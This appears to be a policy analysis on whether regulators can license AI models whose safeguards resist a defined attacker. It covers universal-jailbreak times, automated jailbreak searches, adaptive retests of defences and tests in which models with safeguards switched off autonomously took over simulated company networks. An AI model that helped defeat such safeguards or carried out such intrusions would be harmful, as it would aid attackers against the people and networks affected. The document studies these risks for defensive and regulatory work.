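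RAND has evidence that attacks are spreading to less skilled people. In its first study, novices and technically trained participants had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. With simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Because both the model and the way of using it had changed, the comparison does not show how much more dangerous any single approved model became.

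The evidence that more people are attempting attacks is weaker. Guru, Moix and Klein (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. They write that the number of attackers is also growing, but they chose accounts they knew enough about to analyse, so the sample cannot show how many people tried.

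New tools can make an approved model more useful to attackers even if its developer never changes the model. AISI reported that on a standard set of software engineering tasks in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. In mid-2026 the institute found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A capability test that stopped after $100 of computing might therefore miss what an attacker could do with $1,000.

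### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

AISI's 2025 report compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

The comparison is good evidence that defences improved between releases, but it cannot show how long an approved safeguard lasts. To find that out, the institute would have to keep the newer model's original safeguards unchanged and attack it again later, using the methods available by then.

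The 10-minute attack on the older model also relied on other people's work, because it used a publicly known vulnerability. The tester had to invent a new attack for the newer model.

AISI's results from spring 2026 are hard to add to this trend. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request tested, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

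The earlier, seven-hour test was about biology, which developers often defend best, so the drop to six hours does not mean that defences got worse. In another of AISI's 2025 comparisons, the same model took five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for requests of another kind. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. AISI later had difficulty getting Claude Fable 5 through a whole attack, which suggests that defences against hacking have improved.

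OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks.

Such progress probably depends on continued spending. AISI found that a model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resists attacks (R² was about 0.1). It thinks the developer's effort matters most. A company that moved its security staff to a newer model could therefore let an older approved model's safeguards fall behind new attacks.

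### Retests against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues retested published defences with attacks designed to defeat them, using mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers.

In October 2026, AISI tested a defence that removes dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models. The filtering worked and was selective, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. It would be a real obstacle to someone who only asks the model for help, but someone who can retrain the model might restore the missing ability.

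Nasr and colleagues found that breach rates rose from near zero to over 90% for most defences, but much of that rise probably reflects poor initial testing rather than better attacks. They relied mostly on general techniques that had existed for years, so the defences may have been equally fragile when they were published. If so, a regulator that had approved them on the original evidence would have been wrong from the start.

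### What a budget buys when AI does the work

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

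Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The test network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The $168 is therefore not the price of breaking into a real company with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An outsider would first need a jailbreak or an unprotected copy of the model, and might then face defenders who notice the intrusion. Irregular's separate test, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a serious risk to real systems but no successful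 attacks on fully hardened targets.

Even so, the result suggests that headcount is a poor measure of how capable an attacker is. RAND's weakest class of model-weight thief is one person with up to $1,000, enough for five runs at the median price. A regulator that assumed this person could do only a few days of amateur work would badly underestimate them if they had access to an unprotected model of this kind.

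Technical skill may also be a less useful measure than it used to be. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring account belonged to a group that ran an espionage campaign through Claude Code. People chose the goals and controlled the final theft of data, while the model did most of the work in between. The group used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used.

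This evidence is limited because Claude itself graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and because the sample includes only people Anthropic caught. The most skilled attackers may be the best at avoiding detection.

Money remains a better measure of an attacker than headcount because somebody has to pay for the computing, but how much it buys depends heavily on the model. One long run on an AISI test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 11, 21 or 840 runs. The models are not equally capable, so these prices don't show how fast the cost of a successful attack is falling.

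Attackers can also use models that did not exist when the regulator made its decision. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, attackers could get abilities similar to a newly licensed model's within about half a year by using an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove. But AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

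### How long a safety margin lasts

A developer could allow for such changes by making its safeguards stronger than they initially need to be. Suppose the reference adversary can spend $30,000, and the cheapest successful attack costs $300,000 on the day of approval. If that cost halves every four months, it falls to $37,500 after a year, and the adversary can afford the attack after about 13 months.

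More generally, if an attack costs M times the adversary's budget at first and the cost halves every h months, the margin lasts

T = h × log₂ M

months. In the example, this is 4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 13.3. The following table gives the result for other invented values.

| Initial margin | Cost halves every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
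| 10 times | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 53 months | 80 months |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 80 months | 120 months |

If attack costs halve every four months, making the safeguards ten times as expensive to defeat adds only 13 months of protection. A margin that lasted for a five-year licence would have to be a factor of about 33,000 (2¹⁵), so the cheapest attack would have to cost almost $1 billion on the first day of the licence.

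Slowing the decline helps more. Suppose the developer's improvements alone would double the cost of an attack every six months. Combined with the halving every four months, they would make the cost halve every twelve months (1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12), and the tenfold margin would last 40 months. If the improvements doubled the cost every four months, the margin would never shrink. Copies of an open-weight model would get none of these improvements.

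Real costs would probably fall in jumps. A published universal jailbreak could cut the cost of an attack from $300,000 to almost nothing in a day, and a patch could raise it again the next week. The risk can also grow while the cost stays the same if more people try or the model helps them more, and the formula leaves out both changes.

### What it would take to measure a real rate

To estimate how fast the cost of an attack falls, researchers would have to keep a copy of an approved model with its original safeguards and attack it again every few months. Each time, they would use the best methods then available and record what they spent on labour, computing and any jailbreaks they bought. They would also have to count failed attempts, since averaging only the successful attacks would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. For a hosted model, a second series of tests on the updated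 version would show how much the developer's fixes help.

One retest would not be enough to measure how fast attacks improve. Over a year, a cost that halves every four months falls to an eighth of its starting value, while one that halves every twelve months falls to half, a fourfold difference. Replacing a mediocre red team with a good one could easily produce a difference that large, so researchers would need to test with several teams on several dates. To track the other changes, they would also need counts of people attempting misuse, adjusted for improvements in detection, and the dates on which jailbreaks became public.

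Existing tests provide some of the data needed to measure how fast attacks improve. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, but its report gives jailbreak times for only a few, which it does not name. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its automated method cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for each of the two strongest models. These figures come from a single round of tests. FAR.AI plans to add new models and attacks, but it would have to rerun the improved attacks on the original four models to measure how fast the cost of jailbreaking them falls.

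Developers are best placed to measure how quickly an approval goes out of date, because they have the old models, the old filters and the records of attempted misuse. They would need to test new jailbreaks on old safeguards. OpenAI already does the reverse, testing whether jailbreaks from earlier periods work on its newest model. Nobody seems to have published a series of tests of new jailbreaks on old safeguards, so the four months in the example could be far too long or far too short.

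## Can a finding against a limited attacker support a licence?

A sceptic could argue that no test against a defined attacker justifies a licence, for four reasons:

1. A licence lasts for years, so the finding behind it must stay true for years.
2. Tests show only that safeguards resist the attacker the regulator defined.
3. That attacker's methods will improve.
4. More capable attackers already exist.

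If attack methods improve, the finding will probably become false before the licence expires. If stronger attackers exist, the finding never covered the people who could do the most harm. The sceptic concludes that in either case the regulator has licensed a model without knowing that it is safe. No single author seems to defend the whole argument, but each premise has serious support, some of it from AI companies.

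### How well the premises hold

A finding must last as long as the licence it supports, but the regulator can shorten the licence. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and must write a new safety case once actual progress exceeds that allowance. The allowance covers what the model can do, but a developer could add another for jailbreaks. Shortening the licence doesn't help if people can keep using the model after the licence ends, as they can when its weights are published.

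As Carlini and colleagues insist, a test shows resistance only to the attacker tested. But safeguards that stop a strong attacker should also stop weaker ones of the same kind, so a good red team's results apply to many more attackers than the team imitates. A month of failed jailbreaks is still no evidence that the safeguards would stop a different kind of attacker, such as a bribed employee.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasons that designing a plant's security around the design basis threat gives reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected. Its tests alone are not enough to support that conclusion. The conclusion also depends on assuming that somebody else will deal with stronger attackers or that such attackers could do only limited damage.

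AI developers provide some of the best support for the premise that attack methods improve. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, says that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Clymer and colleagues also expect safeguards to become less effective as more people attack them. Neither concludes that developers should keep such models off the market. Anthropic tries to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. This is a reasonable answer to the sceptic if the developer can notice an attack and respond in time.

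Stronger attackers exist, and the nuclear commission admits that it can't address every possible attack. Amodei similarly writes that people can make AI's risks very small but never zero. If the existence of a stronger attacker ruled out a licence, nobody could license a reactor or a passport chip. What such an attacker would gain from the model and who else would stop them matter more. A leading state gains little from a model that helps amateurs but might gain a great deal from one that automates research.

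A finding against a limited attacker is too weak to support a licence if nobody can repair the safeguards or withdraw the model in time, or if stronger attackers would gain a lot and nobody else is ready to stop them.

### How the definition affects the finding

Suppose a regulator licenses a model in January because it resists all 67 techniques in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. In June, somebody publishes a new technique that defeats it. The model still meets the standard, so the finding remains true and the developer has broken no condition. But the finding is now weak evidence that the public is safe.

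Suppose the regulator had instead required the safeguards to withstand anyone with $30,000 and a few weeks. The model would fail this requirement as soon as such a person could afford the new technique. Safeguards that met the requirement in January would fail it in June, although its meaning had not changed and the developer had done nothing wrong.

Even "$30,000" is ambiguous, since it could mean what that sum bought on the day of approval or what it buys now. The first reading makes the definition close to a fixed list of methods, because later inventions don't count. A developer would prefer that reading, so the regulator should state which one applies.

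The two kinds of definition can work together. The licence could define the attacker by resources at current prices, while the regulator keeps a dated list of techniques that every model must resist. Resisting every technique on the list would be necessary to meet the requirement, but not sufficient. If a new technique beat the safeguards, the developer would get a deadline to repair them rather than an immediate fine, because no developer can prevent other people from inventing attacks.

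### Four things a regulator could find

A regulator could mean quite different things by finding that safeguards are adequate.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards withstand the attacker today | Attacks by a red team with at least the attacker's skill, money, time and access | Attackers may do better next month |
| They will withstand the attacker for a stated period | The same tests, a safety margin and a measured rate at which attacks get cheaper | Nobody has measured the rate |
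| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of how many people try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do, plus a limit on acceptable risk | Several of the estimates are guesses |
| The developer can detect and repair failures in time | Records and drills that show how long detection and repair take, and an estimate of how quickly an attacker could do harm | It fails if the attacker needs only a few answers |

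Existing tests come closest to supporting the finding about today. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them in June, and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That is encouraging, but to make a finding about a particular attacker, the researchers would also have to state who they think would fail to get through, and after how much effort.

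A regulator would need to know how fast attacks are improving to find that the safeguards will hold for a year. Until somebody measures that rate, it could make such a finding only for short periods or with very large margins.

A finding of acceptable risk is the most informative, because it is about harm rather than tests. It also has to count harm caused by attackers stronger than the reference adversary. But proposed limits can be far stricter than any available evidence can support. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A record of safe operation could not show that a system meets this limit, because a regulator would need about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10 million.

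Even a developer with excellent safeguards would struggle to show that it meets that limit. Righetti's median estimates imply that AI able to teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks would, without further safeguards, add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If such an epidemic would kill at least 1,000 people, and a single model were responsible for the whole increase, its safeguards would have to remove all but one part in 85,000 of the added risk. The estimates are too uncertain to support such a precise claim. A regulator that wanted to use this kind of finding would probably have to choose a looser limit or accept a good deal of expert judgement.

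A finding of timely repair asks for less foresight. The regulator does not have to predict which jailbreak will appear, only that the developer will deal with it before anyone can use it to cause serious harm. In symbols, the developer needs

D + R < H

where D is the time until it detects a jailbreak in use, R is the time it then takes to repair the safeguards or restrict access, and H is the time an attacker needs, once they have the jailbreak, to get enough help to do serious harm.

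Averages aren't enough to show this. Suppose universal jailbreaks stay usable for ten days on average, with the same chance of being stopped on every day. About 5% of them would then last more than 30 days. If four appeared each year, there would be 20 during a five-year licence, and the chance that at least one lasted more than 30 days would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even a developer that repairs jailbreaks in ten days on average would probably leave at least one open for more than a month. A regulator should ask about the slowest repairs and require the developer to restrict access when a repair takes too long.

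A regulator could also measure detection directly by giving a red team a working jailbreak, letting the team use it through ordinary accounts, and timing how long the developer takes to notice. This would resemble the mock attacks at nuclear plants, but would be much cheaper to repeat. Detection also has drawbacks for users. Anthropic keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt it with customers.

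### Where repair and withdrawal are possible

How people reach the model determines which of these findings a regulator can use.

| How people reach the model | Can the developer repair the safeguards? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning access | Yes, but repairs may not work on every customer's version | Yes |
| Open-weight | Not on existing copies | No |
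| Stolen weights | No | No |

A hosted model can support any of the four findings, given enough evidence. Anthropic showed that both withdrawal and repair are possible when it switched Fable 5 off for every customer in June 2026 and restored it less than three weeks later with a new filter. But Amazon's researchers had found the technique that the filter blocks, so the episode isn't evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring would catch a criminal using such a technique. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove answers that attackers have already saved.

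Fine-tuning access makes all these findings harder to support, because the developer may have to protect thousands of versions of the model, each trained on a different customer's data. The developer can still switch the model off. The red team must be able to fine-tune the model to support a finding about its current safeguards, and a finding of timely repair also requires the developer to be able to tell which versions a new attack affects. A regulator could license fine-tuning separately, so that it could suspend that service without removing everyone else's access to the ordinary model.

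The sceptic's argument is strongest against open-weight models. Neither an expiry date nor a repair deadline affects copies that people have already downloaded, so the finding would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including against tools not yet invented. Attackers can also remove the safeguards, so a successful test of refusal training or filters provides little assurance.

The remaining option is a finding of acceptable risk based on what the model can do without its safeguards. A developer might show that even an expert could not restore the dangerous abilities, or that other models already provide the same help. It might also argue that open-weight models make society more resilient, perhaps by helping people find and fix software flaws. Clymer and colleagues mention the resilience argument but leave it outside their safety case. The argument is plausible for some kinds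 of hacking, where a defender can install a patch, but weaker for biological weapons, where an effective defence may take years to develop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) seems to rule out publishing the weights of models in its second and third tiers, because it recommends making it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with modified weights. A developer who published the weights could meet this recommendation only if the model remained harmless after modification, and such a model probably would not belong in those tiers.

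Once someone has **stolen the weights**, nobody can repair or withdraw the copy. A regulator must therefore base its finding on whether the developer can prevent theft, or interrupt it before the thief has a complete copy. This affects the licence for a hosted model too. In the invented example used earlier, a protected model added 0.01 successful attacks a year and an unprotected one added 0.16. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a thief steals the weights and publishes them. After five years, the chance that this has happened is about 23%, and the expected yearly number of added successes is

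0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.16 ≈ 0.044

The possibility of theft has more than quadrupled the risk, although the filters are just as effective as before. A regulator that considered misuse and theft separately could approve both sets of safeguards and still accept too much total risk.

### Why nuclear licensing is only a partial precedent

American regulators have based nuclear plant licences on a limited attacker for decades. Two things that make this reasonable for a nuclear plant are mostly missing for AI, so the precedent does not refute the sceptic.

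One difference between nuclear plants and AI models is that attacks on plants don't spread easily. A group that defeats the guards at one plant would need more people, weapons and planning to attack another, which would be on alert. A software flaw shared by several plants could be an exception. A universal jailbreak for a hosted model can work for every customer on the same day, and one person can post it for everyone else. A small mistake about the attacker could therefore help thousands of people at once if it concerns an AI model, rather than putting a single plant at risk.

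The government has also accepted responsibility for attacks that plant owners need not defend against, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has evidence about what would happen if one succeeded. Aircraft attacks are the clearest example. About 820 comments on the commission's 2007 rule supported protecting reactors from planes with steel barriers or something similar. The commission rejected the idea, left stopping the aircraft to other federal bodies, and made plant owners responsible for limiting the damage.

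The commission tested both parts of this arrangement. Engineering studies of a limited number of plants found that a large airliner was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release enough radioactivity to harm the public. They also found that staff would have time to respond if there were a release. In March 2006, the commission held an exercise with the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to practise who would do what. The commission's licences therefore depend on more than a plant's ability to defeat the design basis threat.

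Nobody has a comparable duty for AI. Intelligence agencies could warn a developer about foreign spies, but no law makes them responsible for stopping every theft that a licence doesn't require the developer to prevent. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel biological or chemical attack and suggest to policymakers how to detect and respond to one. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to handle software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Amodei also welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents. These measures might limit the damage from an attacker stronger than the licence assumes, but none commits anyone to stopping one.

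The American military protects American reactors, and most of the people at risk from a reactor accident live nearby. A licensed AI model, however, may have users and victims in countries whose governments had no part in the licence and never agreed to deal with the residual threat.

A regulator could partly copy the nuclear approach by listing the attackers it excludes, naming the agency responsible for each, and testing the arrangement with exercises. If no agency accepted responsibility for, say, thieves backed by a leading state, the regulator would have to either show that the harm they could do was acceptable or refuse the licence.

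### Conditions that could keep a finding true

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health records, and outlines a mandatory scheme for developers of high-risk AI. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier, and submit a security plan for approval and inspection. Afterwards it would face audits, quarterly risk reports and government penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. A regulator could add conditions to address attackers who improve.

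A developer can build in a safety margin by testing against a stronger attacker than the licence requires. It can also have its filter block requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing dangerous. A margin makes the product worse for honest users every day but helps only when somebody attacks. Anthropic blocked probably harmless requests on a larger scale for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many users complained, and the filter it added in June blocked even more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

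A licence that expires sooner limits how far attack methods can advance before the next full review. The expiry date should depend on the margin and the best available guess about how fast attacks will improve, not on administrative convenience. A year might be too long for a model with a small margin. But if every renewal took six months of testing, a one-year licence would occupy the developer and regulator for half of each year, and they might start to treat the tests as a formality.

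A licence could require continuous red-teaming, in which developers keep searching for weaknesses after release, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but a regulator would need to check this work for itself. Mitch and colleagues found that firms are less likely to comply fully when they assess themselves. When the American health department began auditing a sample of organisations that handle health records, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors had also vouched for their own security, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked multifactor login. Finding a jailbreak takes more skill than checking for multifactor login, so AI developers' assurances deserve at least as much scrutiny as those contractors' did.

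Different failures need different response deadlines. Anthropic proposes to start deploying initial fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. However, its example of the most severe kind is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A licence should require urgent action much earlier, when a jailbreak could plausibly lead to such an attack. It should also require the developer to restrict access if a repair is late. These deadlines would not address jailbreaks that nobody has noticed.

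The licence should state in advance which events would make the regulator reconsider its finding. These could include a universal jailbreak that a novice can copy, a sharp fall in the cost of attacks, a new way for customers to use the model, or a new tool for attackers. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, AI models with their safeguards off defeated a network that had passed a security design review. A result like that would be a good reason to recheck any finding about weight theft that assumed human hackers.

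Only some jailbreaks should reopen a licence. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only the probably harmless requests that safeguards block as a safety margin, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. A regulator could require a repair for minor and narrow jailbreaks and a full review for universal ones. But a narrow jailbreak might still justify a review if it gave an expert the one answer they needed.

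The events of June 2026 show how much harm a badly designed power of suspension can do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. For a short time, the United States therefore had something like a licence for AI models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so Americans lost access too.

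The government also did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nor did it publish a clear reason for ending the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance around the world. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Other developers can have learned little from the episode about how strong their safeguards need to be.

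A better condition would state what justifies a suspension, who decides, how the developer can appeal, and what it must show to have the model restored. It could also let the regulator suspend one ability at a time. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8. A regulator could require all hacking requests to go to the weaker model during a repair, while people keep using the stronger model for everything else. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators rarely use their harshest penalties and usually first ask for a plan to correct the problem. That works for a missing login check, but someone with a universal jailbreak may misuse the model before the plan is ready.

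Some details would help attackers, such as the exact test requests, the current prices of jailbreaks and the filters' known weaknesses. The regulator could put these in a confidential annex and update it more often than the licence, as the nuclear commission does with its restricted documents. Secrecy also makes it easier to weaken the definition of the attacker without anyone noticing, so the attacker's goal, approximate resources and kind of access should be public, along with the type of finding the regulator made. An independent reviewer with clearance could check that the secret details match the public description.

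Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation includes similar limits. It would let an agency update its guidance, with procedural, judicial and structural protections against too much discretion. The agency would also review at least once a year which developers the law covers. It would make sense to review the definition of the attacker at the same time, since an outdated definition could weaken the law as much as an outdated list of companies.

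### Setting the attacker too high or too low

If a regulator chooses too strong an attacker, few or no models will qualify. Anthropic made this complaint about the June order, arguing that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, but the evidence partly supports it. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A rule that safeguards must withstand the Institute's best experts, with no time limit, would have kept all those systems off the market.

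People would also lose the benefits of the models, including the security work that lets defenders find flaws before criminals do. Some users would switch to unlicensed open-weight models with weaker protection. But delaying a new model is different from recalling one that people already depend on. Anthropic voluntarily paused general releases in November, so a regulator's refusal to license a new model need not be a disaster.

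Requiring safeguards to withstand a strong attacker also favours large companies. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks in one model family, which a small developer couldn't afford. Mitch and colleagues report that firms with fewer than 50 employees see American security rules as a serious barrier to defence work. They recommend matching the requirements to the risk and to each organisation's capacity. Matching them to risk makes sense for AI, since most models would need little protection. But it would be a mistake to assume a weaker attacker for a developer with less capacity, because a terrorist can do as much harm with a small company's model as with a large company's. It would be better to help small developers meet the same standard, for example by lending them a government red team. The American government already offers small defence contractors free advice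 and training when it can't relax the requirements.

If the regulator chooses too weak an attacker, the licence may do more harm than no licence. Customers, investors and other governments may treat it as proof of safety, and the developer may stop improving its safeguards once it has passed. Buhl and colleagues note a similar complaint from critics of safety cases in other industries, who say that such cases can provide false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little evidence either way.

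Developers and users complain at once when a regulator assumes too strong an attacker. If the assumed attacker is too weak, the licensing system appears to work smoothly until somebody exploits the gap. A regulator that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to assume too weak an attacker.

The right balance between refusing safe models and licensing ones with inadequate safeguards depends heavily on whether the regulator can reverse its decision. Suppose that refusing a licence for a safe model costs society $5 billion, and licensing one with inadequate safeguards causes an average of $500 billion in harm. Refusal is cheaper whenever the chance of inadequate safeguards is above about 1%. If the regulator could withdraw the model early enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm, refusal would be cheaper only above about 9%.

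On the same evidence, a regulator could therefore reasonably license a hosted model but refuse permission to publish its weights. For the hosted model, it should also assume a more capable attacker for weight theft than for misuse, because the developer can later ban a misuser but cannot recover stolen weights.
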